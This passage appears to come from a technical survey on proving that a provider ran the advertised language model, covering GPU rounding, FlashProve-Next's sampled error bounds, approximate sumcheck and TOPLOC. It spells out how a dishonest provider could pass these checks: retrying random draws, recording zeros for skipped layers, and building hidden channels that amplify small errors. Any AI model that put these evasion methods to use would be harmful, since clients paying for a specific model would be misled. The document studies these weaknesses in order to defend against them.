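The number of bits a matrix unit keeps can explain such a gap. If it aligns all four products to the largest one and keeps 24 bits, the smallest increment it can represent is 2^−8, or about 0.0039, so it cuts both small products to zero. With 26 bits, the increment is about 0.00098, so it keeps both small products and the total is 0.00195. But Badash and colleagues found the same overall structure in both chip generations, so the software may also have arranged the products differently.

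NVIDIA does not fully document these details, but researchers can recover them by experiment. To find the order of addition, Badash and colleagues set a subset of the products to very large values that cancel out, and the rest to tiny values. If the total is the same as when the subset contains only zeros, the hardware must add up that subset separately before combining it with the rest. Otherwise some of the tiny values would have been lost to rounding when added to the large ones. Further tests determine the internal precision, the direction of rounding and the treatment of subnormals. The resulting emulator reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices exactly on an ordinary processor.

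Such an emulator can serve as a draft specification, although tests cannot cover every input. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with the hardware on about 10 million random inputs, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If a chip and its published model differed on some rare input, an honest provider could not prove the output that its own GPU computed.

The software above the matrix unit needs a specification too. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) define a descriptor that records everything that affects the bits of a matrix product and omits settings that affect only speed. They used it to rebuild the arithmetic of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, in an open programming language. The rebuilt kernels matched cuBLAS in every bit on three recent GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug the researchers found in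 cuBLAS.

Together, these studies indicate what a public kernel specification would have to fix.

| Part of the specification | Example of a choice |
|---|---|
| Products per matrix instruction | 8 or 16 |
| Arithmetic inside the instruction | Number of bits kept; rounding or truncation |
| Division of a long sum | One run of 5,120 products or four runs of 1,280 |
| Order of combining partial sums | One after another or in pairs |
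| Format of partial sums | 32-bit or 16-bit |
| Multiplication followed by addition | One rounding for both or one for each |
| Rounding to the output format | Before or after later operations in the same kernel |
| Subnormal numbers | Kept or set to zero |

The same source code can compile to different arithmetic, so publishing it is not enough to guarantee the same result. Yang and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's driver sometimes produces the final machine code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the result. Their remedy is a checker that compares compiled kernels and identifies those that must give the same bits.

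The descriptor used by Yang and colleagues lacks some of the detail a circuit needs. They assume that a matrix instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once at the end. This simplification is harmless when both kernels run on the same matrix unit, but a circuit has no matrix unit, so it must specify any truncation explicitly.

The truncation also removes most of the saving from larger instructions. Handling 16 products per instruction reduces the roundings in a sum of 5,120 products from more than 5,000 to 320. But the A100 truncates every product to its 26-bit window, and the circuit has to check each truncation. The 5,120-by-5,120 matrix in the example therefore still needs about 26 million range checks per token.

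## Accepting floating-point results within a tolerance

An exact proof of floating-point inference needs a full specification of the GPU kernel and a check for nearly every rounding. A verifier could instead accept any result within a tolerance of a reference. The provider could then keep its floating-point engine, and changes in batch size or order of addition would not matter as long as the results stayed within the tolerance.

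Song's FlashProve-Next, the design for closed commercial models with a secret sampling key, takes this approach.

### Checking each block from its recorded inputs

While the engine generates a reply, FlashProve-Next records the inputs of every matrix product and attention operation, the stored keys and values, and the vectors that pass between layers. This record takes up 0.82 MB per token on Qwen3-0.6B. When the reply is complete, the prover commits to the record. A hash of the commitment and the reply then selects a random sample of blocks. A block is roughly one matrix product or attention operation and the small operations that follow it.

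For each sampled block, the proof computes a reference output from the recorded inputs and the committed weights. It then checks that the engine's recorded output lies within an error bound for that operation. The proof computes each reference output in integer arithmetic, but only for a single block, and never uses it as input to another block.

FlashProve-Next computes the reference for each block from the input that the engine actually used, including any earlier error, so errors don't accumulate across blocks in the comparison. Suppose each of 20 blocks doubles its input and adds a rounding error of up to 0.01. If the verifier compared the last output with a separate run of all 20 blocks, it would need a tolerance of about 10,000, because each block doubles the errors from earlier blocks. With FlashProve-Next, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough at every block.

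The provider also can't record one value as a block's output and a different one as the next block's input, because both blocks use the same entry in the record. The model's committed structure determines which entry they use.

Recording fewer results would make the check useless. Song tested a version that compared results only at the ends of layers and carried the error bounds through all the operations in between. On Qwen3-0.6B, the median bound was 7 × 10^87 times the size of the change the layer makes to its vector, so almost any result would have passed.

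### How large an error each operation may have

A provider publishes its error bounds, which Song calls rounding contracts, as part of the model commitment. The simplest ones limit the error from storing a number in a given format. Rounding to BF16 changes the number by at most one part in 256, or 0.4%, and rounding to the 8-bit format E4M3 changes it by at most one part in 16.

For sums of products, Song's bound is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, because the rounding errors depend on the size of the products. For example, if a matrix product adds 1,000 and −999, the result is 1. If the rounding error can be one part in 100,000 of the products' combined size, it could reach 0.02, or 2% of the result. A fixed tolerance of 1% would reject this honestly computed result, and a much looser one would accept excessive errors in other sums. Song's bound covers every permitted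 way of dividing and ordering the sum, so the engine doesn't have to be deterministic.

Bounds for later operations in the same block build on the bounds for earlier ones. If an input may be off by some amount, the proof bounds how much that could change the output and adds the operation's own rounding error. For most operations in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the median bound was between 0.4% and 3% of the output.

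Extremely small numbers need an extra allowance. In Song's example, the GPU rounds 1,024 tiny attention weights to zero, but the values they multiply are enormous. The exact output is about 2^−81, and the engine returns 0. A bound based only on percentages would reject this result, even though the engine followed the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

### Sampling and its limits

If a share s of the computation is bad and the proof checks k random samples, it catches at least one bad sample with probability

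1 − (1 − s)^k

If the share s of bad blocks is 10%, the probability that 20 samples include at least one bad block is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. FlashProve-Next weights the samples by the amount of computation each block requires, so s is a share of the total computation rather than of the number of blocks.

By default, the verifier draws 105 samples from each of three groups: computation on the input, computation for generated tokens, and the choice of those tokens. The first two are sampled separately so that a long prompt doesn't make it harder to detect a reply from a model that uses less compute. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for about 5% of the total computation. Such a model could write the whole reply, and only about 5% of a single combined group would be incorrect.

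The formula gives the chance for one draw, but a provider that dislikes its sample can change a random value in the commitment and draw again before publishing anything. The table shows the average number of draws the provider would need to avoid every bad block in one group.

| Bad share of the group | Chance that 105 samples catch it | Average draws until a sample misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.1 |
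| 1% | 65% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 99.998% | 64,000 |
| 25% | almost 100% | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 4 × 10^31 |

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured the time per draw in a related system that proves a random selection of an integer model's layers. A draw took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so 64,000 draws would take about 13 minutes. Their proof of Llama-2-70B sampled only 3 of 161 sections, so it would catch a single bad section less than 2% of the time even without repeated draws.

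Song uses 105 samples because it allows for 2^64 draws over the lifetime of a service. If half of the computation is bad, the chance that any of those draws succeeds is at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41. In an alternative mode, the client supplies a random seed after the provider has committed, which prevents retries that take little compute. Song uses 51 samples per group in this mode.

The default threshold is one half, so the proved statement remains true if just under half of the computation in a group is wrong. Song writes that a provider could make errors on this scale in every response and still be accepted. In practice the sampling is stricter, because a single bad sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of the computation were wrong, only about one draw in 2^102 would pass. But the guarantee doesn't rule out error rates below one half, and the table shows that a provider willing to retry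 could pass with 10% of the computation wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% in all three groups would require about 6.6 times as much proving work.

### Catching a cheaper computation

Song chose one half because the usual ways of saving money change most of the computation. The next table shows test results for Qwen3-0.6B. The third column counts only blocks that fail their own check. The last column also counts blocks that depend on a failed block up to three sub-layers back, as the design does.

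| Method of cheating | Computation saved | Bad share, own check only | Bad share, with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen2.5-0.5B instead | 21% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Cutting weights to 4 bits | not given | 68.1% | 100% |
| Cutting weights and activations to 8-bit floats | not given | 68.1% | 100% |
| Limiting attention to 16 tokens | 8–41% | 7.8% | 100% |
| Skipping every other layer and recording zeros | 38% | 0.011% | 98.7% |

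The last row shows why the dependencies matter. Any weight matrix times zero is zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros as the inputs of its matrix products, and pass nearly all the checks, failing only on some small normalisation steps. Song's rule also counts the blocks that rely on those steps as bad. Elsewhere in the paper, Song puts the bad share for this case at 38%, which would be below the default threshold.

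A provider could still skip some work without breaking this rule. For example, it could set the prompt's vectors to zero from layer 6 of an 80-layer model onwards. That would remove 92% of the work on the prompt, but only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Song excludes this attack from the design's goals and has not measured how it affects the quality of the reply.

A provider could also ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention. On Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, a program that knew the true attention weights could skip 52 to 55% of the computation and stay within the error bounds. Recording one more number per attention head reduced that share to 33 to 37%. A real provider would not know the weights in advance, so these figures are upper limits.

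### Calibration on real engines

An error bound must also accept honest results. On five models, from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and expert computations, or among 1.96 million rows from normalisation, attention and similar operations.

These results are good, but they can't establish the failure rate Song wants, at most about one response in a million. If the 1.85 million blocks were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above roughly 1.6 per million blocks at 95% confidence, so a proof that checks 210 blocks could still fail for one honest response in 3,000. To support a lower rate, Song relies on a mathematical argument that the bounds cover every result of a kernel that follows its contract.

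By default, PyTorch lets NVIDIA's matrix library store some partial sums in BF16 instead of 32-bit floats. On Qwen3-0.6B, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows outside their bounds, by a factor of up to 31, while the model processed the prompt. Turning the setting off and computing the logits in 32-bit floats reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%.

Song describes the serving engine as unmodified, but a provider would have to make this change and adopt Song's sampling rule, which reduced generation speed by 3.8 to 7.2% on the same model. Recording the intermediate values can slow generation more. In tests on Qwen3-4B, the latest version reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, with the largest losses at long contexts and large batches. The provider still keeps its original floating-point weights and formats, so it avoids the accuracy loss that comes with an integer model.

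### How far the prover has run

Song has produced proofs of complete replies only for small models.

| Model | Samples | GPU | Total proving time | Proof size | Verification on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MiB | 11 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7 s |

The first run covered 152 tokens, including a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning, and took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. It followed dependencies back one step instead of three. The second took about 103 times as long as inference. The third used so few samples that it shows only that the prover can handle a model of this size.

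Song proved only one component of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That test revealed parts of the weights and did not link the computation to the text the client received. Proving a whole reply from a model this large remains future work.

Sampling has not yet reduced the work of producing proofs, even though it leaves most of the computation unchecked. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, although its proofs do not hide the weights. FlashProve-Next hides the weights, the architecture and the positions of the sampled blocks, each of which adds work to the circuit. To keep the total overhead acceptable, Song suggests committing to every response but proving only about 1% of them.

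### When an honest provider cannot produce a proof

Song's main objection to integer proofs is that they sometimes fail for an honest provider that serves a floating-point model, and that these failures leak information about hidden activations. Even rare failures break strict zero knowledge. If one honest request in a million fails, a client who sends a million requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. The provider cannot prevent the leak by announcing an outage whenever a proof fails, because the announcement reveals the same information.

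Sable avoids the mismatch because its server generates the reply with the same integer function that it later proves. Solberg requires this of the system. The integer function chooses every token in the reply, either by greedy decoding or by sampling with the seed. Song's objection therefore applies to proving a substitute for the model that ran, not to integer arithmetic itself.

A small part of the objection still applies to Sable, whose prover has to abort when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range. The abort leaks nothing new when the weights are open, but in a closed model it would depend on secret values. A designer could remove the abort by clipping each out-of-range value to the nearest end of its range, as Sable already does when it adds a layer's output to its input.

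FlashProve-Next makes a similar trade. Its proofs never fail for numerical reasons if every GPU kernel stays within its published bounds. If a kernel exceeds them, honest proofs fail and Song no longer claims strict zero knowledge. The PyTorch result shows that kernels can exceed their bounds with default settings. A provider therefore has to choose between serving a less accurate integer model and relying on tests of its kernels.

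### A sumcheck protocol for approximate numbers

FlashProve-Next tolerates error in the engine's results, but its proof uses exact arithmetic in a finite field. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) allows approximation inside the protocol as well. A version of the paper appeared at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT in 2026.

The ordinary sumcheck protocol proves a sum of 2^v terms in v rounds. In each round the prover sends a polynomial, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim. The verifier then picks a random point r, and the polynomial's value at r becomes the next claim. In the approximate version, the prover and verifier exchange real or complex numbers with limited precision. The verifier lets the sum differ from the previous claim by up to δ in the first round and halves this limit in every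 later round.

Accepting results within a tolerance gives a dishonest prover a new attack. If its claimed sum is wrong by Δ, it can add Δx to the honest polynomial, because the values of Δx at 0 and 1 add up to Δ. The next claim, evaluated at a random point r, is then wrong by Δr. In a finite field, the error disappears only if r is exactly 0. If r is a random real number between 0 and 1, it has a 1% chance of being 0.01 or less, which would remove at least 99% of the error. The prover can try to shrink the rest in later rounds.

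Bitan and colleagues prove that this rarely succeeds when Δ is large enough compared with δ. For a polynomial of degree d in each variable, the probability of accepting a sum that is wrong by Δ is at most roughly

vd/|S| + 2^v × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here |S| is the number of points from which the verifier chooses, and c is about 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. The first term is the error of ordinary sumcheck. The second is the error added by approximation, and it can be large. For a sum of 1,024 terms with degree 2, over the complex numbers, the second term falls to one half only when Δ is about 2 × 10^14 times δ. Models usually run in 16-bit floats, and both parties would need much more precision than that.

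The loss is greater when the prover derives the random points from a hash, as nearly all practical systems do. The prover can then retry each round until it gets a point that shrinks the error. If an interactive protocol of 20 rounds has an error probability of 2^−120, a prover working over the real numbers might need only about 2^18 attempts per round. Bitan and colleagues give an explicit attack that nearly reaches this limit.

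They apply the protocol to products of vectors split among several parties, and leave larger computations to later work. The weaker guarantee does not affect FlashProve-Next, which runs the exact version of sumcheck and expresses each error bound as an inequality between integers. But Bitan and colleagues also warn that if a prover can choose the direction of every error, someone has to work out how far those errors could move the final result, which is difficult for neural networks. That warning does apply to FlashProve-Next.

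### Small errors that steer the output

*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) gives a worst-case result for a verifier that checks each layer of a network against the prover's own values for the previous layer and accepts an error of up to δ in each number. For any network with ReLU activations, Zamir constructs another that computes exactly the same function but lets a dishonest prover steer the output almost anywhere.

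The second network has a few extra channels that carry numbers alongside the original computation. In an honest run, these numbers are all zero. Every layer multiplies them by a constant, and the last layer adds them to the output. A prover can change the output by putting a tiny number into a channel at the first layer and computing everything else correctly.

Zamir gives an example with 20 layers, a tolerance of 0.001 and channels that double an error at each of 18 layers. The prover introduces an error of 0.001, which the channels amplify to about 262. The last layer multiplies this by 0.15, so the output changes by about 40, enough to move a logit from −20 to 20. The weights in these channels do not look unusual, and the network gives normal answers in honest runs, so benchmarks would not reveal the channels.

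The doubling example for FlashProve-Next has the same structure. Each block's reference computation starts from the recorded inputs, which keeps the tolerance small at every block, but no check measures how much the errors together change the reply.

Zamir's result doesn't contradict Song's theorem, which limits how much of the computation lies outside its bounds but doesn't guarantee that the reply is close to the result of an exact run. Zamir's construction also fails against the published form of FlashProve-Next. Zamir allows an error of 0.001 in every number, whereas Song's bound for a matrix product depends on the size of the individual products. The extra channels start with weights of zero, so their products are zero and the bound allows almost no error.

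A provider that designs its own model could probably get around this by feeding an extra channel with two large products that cancel, such as 1,000 and −1,000. If honest runs still gave exactly zero, the model would behave normally, but the bound would be proportional to 2,000, so a small false value could fall within it. Neither Song nor Zamir tests such a model, but Song says that the design offers no protection against a model built to turn small rounding differences into different outputs.

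Ordinary models may not amplify errors in this way. *TAO* (2025), which describes a system for settling disputes about floating-point results, compared the same computations on different devices. In BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152, the average errors were mostly between 10^−6 and 10^−5 and did not grow systematically with depth. This is reassuring for honest runs, where errors partly cancel, but an attacker would choose errors that add up.

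A provider that wants to change a single reply may not need Zamir's attack. If one ten-thousandth of the computation is bad, 105 samples catch it about 1% of the time. The attack matters more for a system that checks every layer, because it would succeed even there. Lim and Yong acknowledge a related gap in their integer system. Its normalisation check accepts a range of values, and they have not proved that all of them lead to the same tokens.

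### TOPLOC

A verifier that holds the weights can check floating-point results much more simply. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. According to Song's summary, the fingerprint encodes the largest values in the model's final vectors. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through the model in one pass and compares its values with the encoded ones, allowing for small numerical differences.

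A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 512-token reply needs about 4 kB. Storing the vectors themselves for Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 kB per 32 tokens. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and verifier used different types of GPU. Checking was also much faster than the original inference.

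These results are statistical. They cover the changes that Ong and colleagues tried, and do not bound what a provider could do by designing its activations to pass the check. TOPLOC also compares two complete runs, so its tolerance has to cover all the numerical error that builds up through the layers.

The fingerprint depends on the reply's text but does not show how the provider chose that text. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it once to obtain a genuine fingerprint. This takes less work than generating the reply with the advertised model, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing reply in parallel. FlashProve-Next guards against this by checking sampled tokens against the sampling rule, and Token-DiFR scores each token against the seed.

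Solberg writes that approximate checks such as TOPLOC do not establish the same thing as an exact proof. They are practical for an auditor of an open-weight model or a company that checks its own servers. A client of a closed model cannot run them because it has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt.
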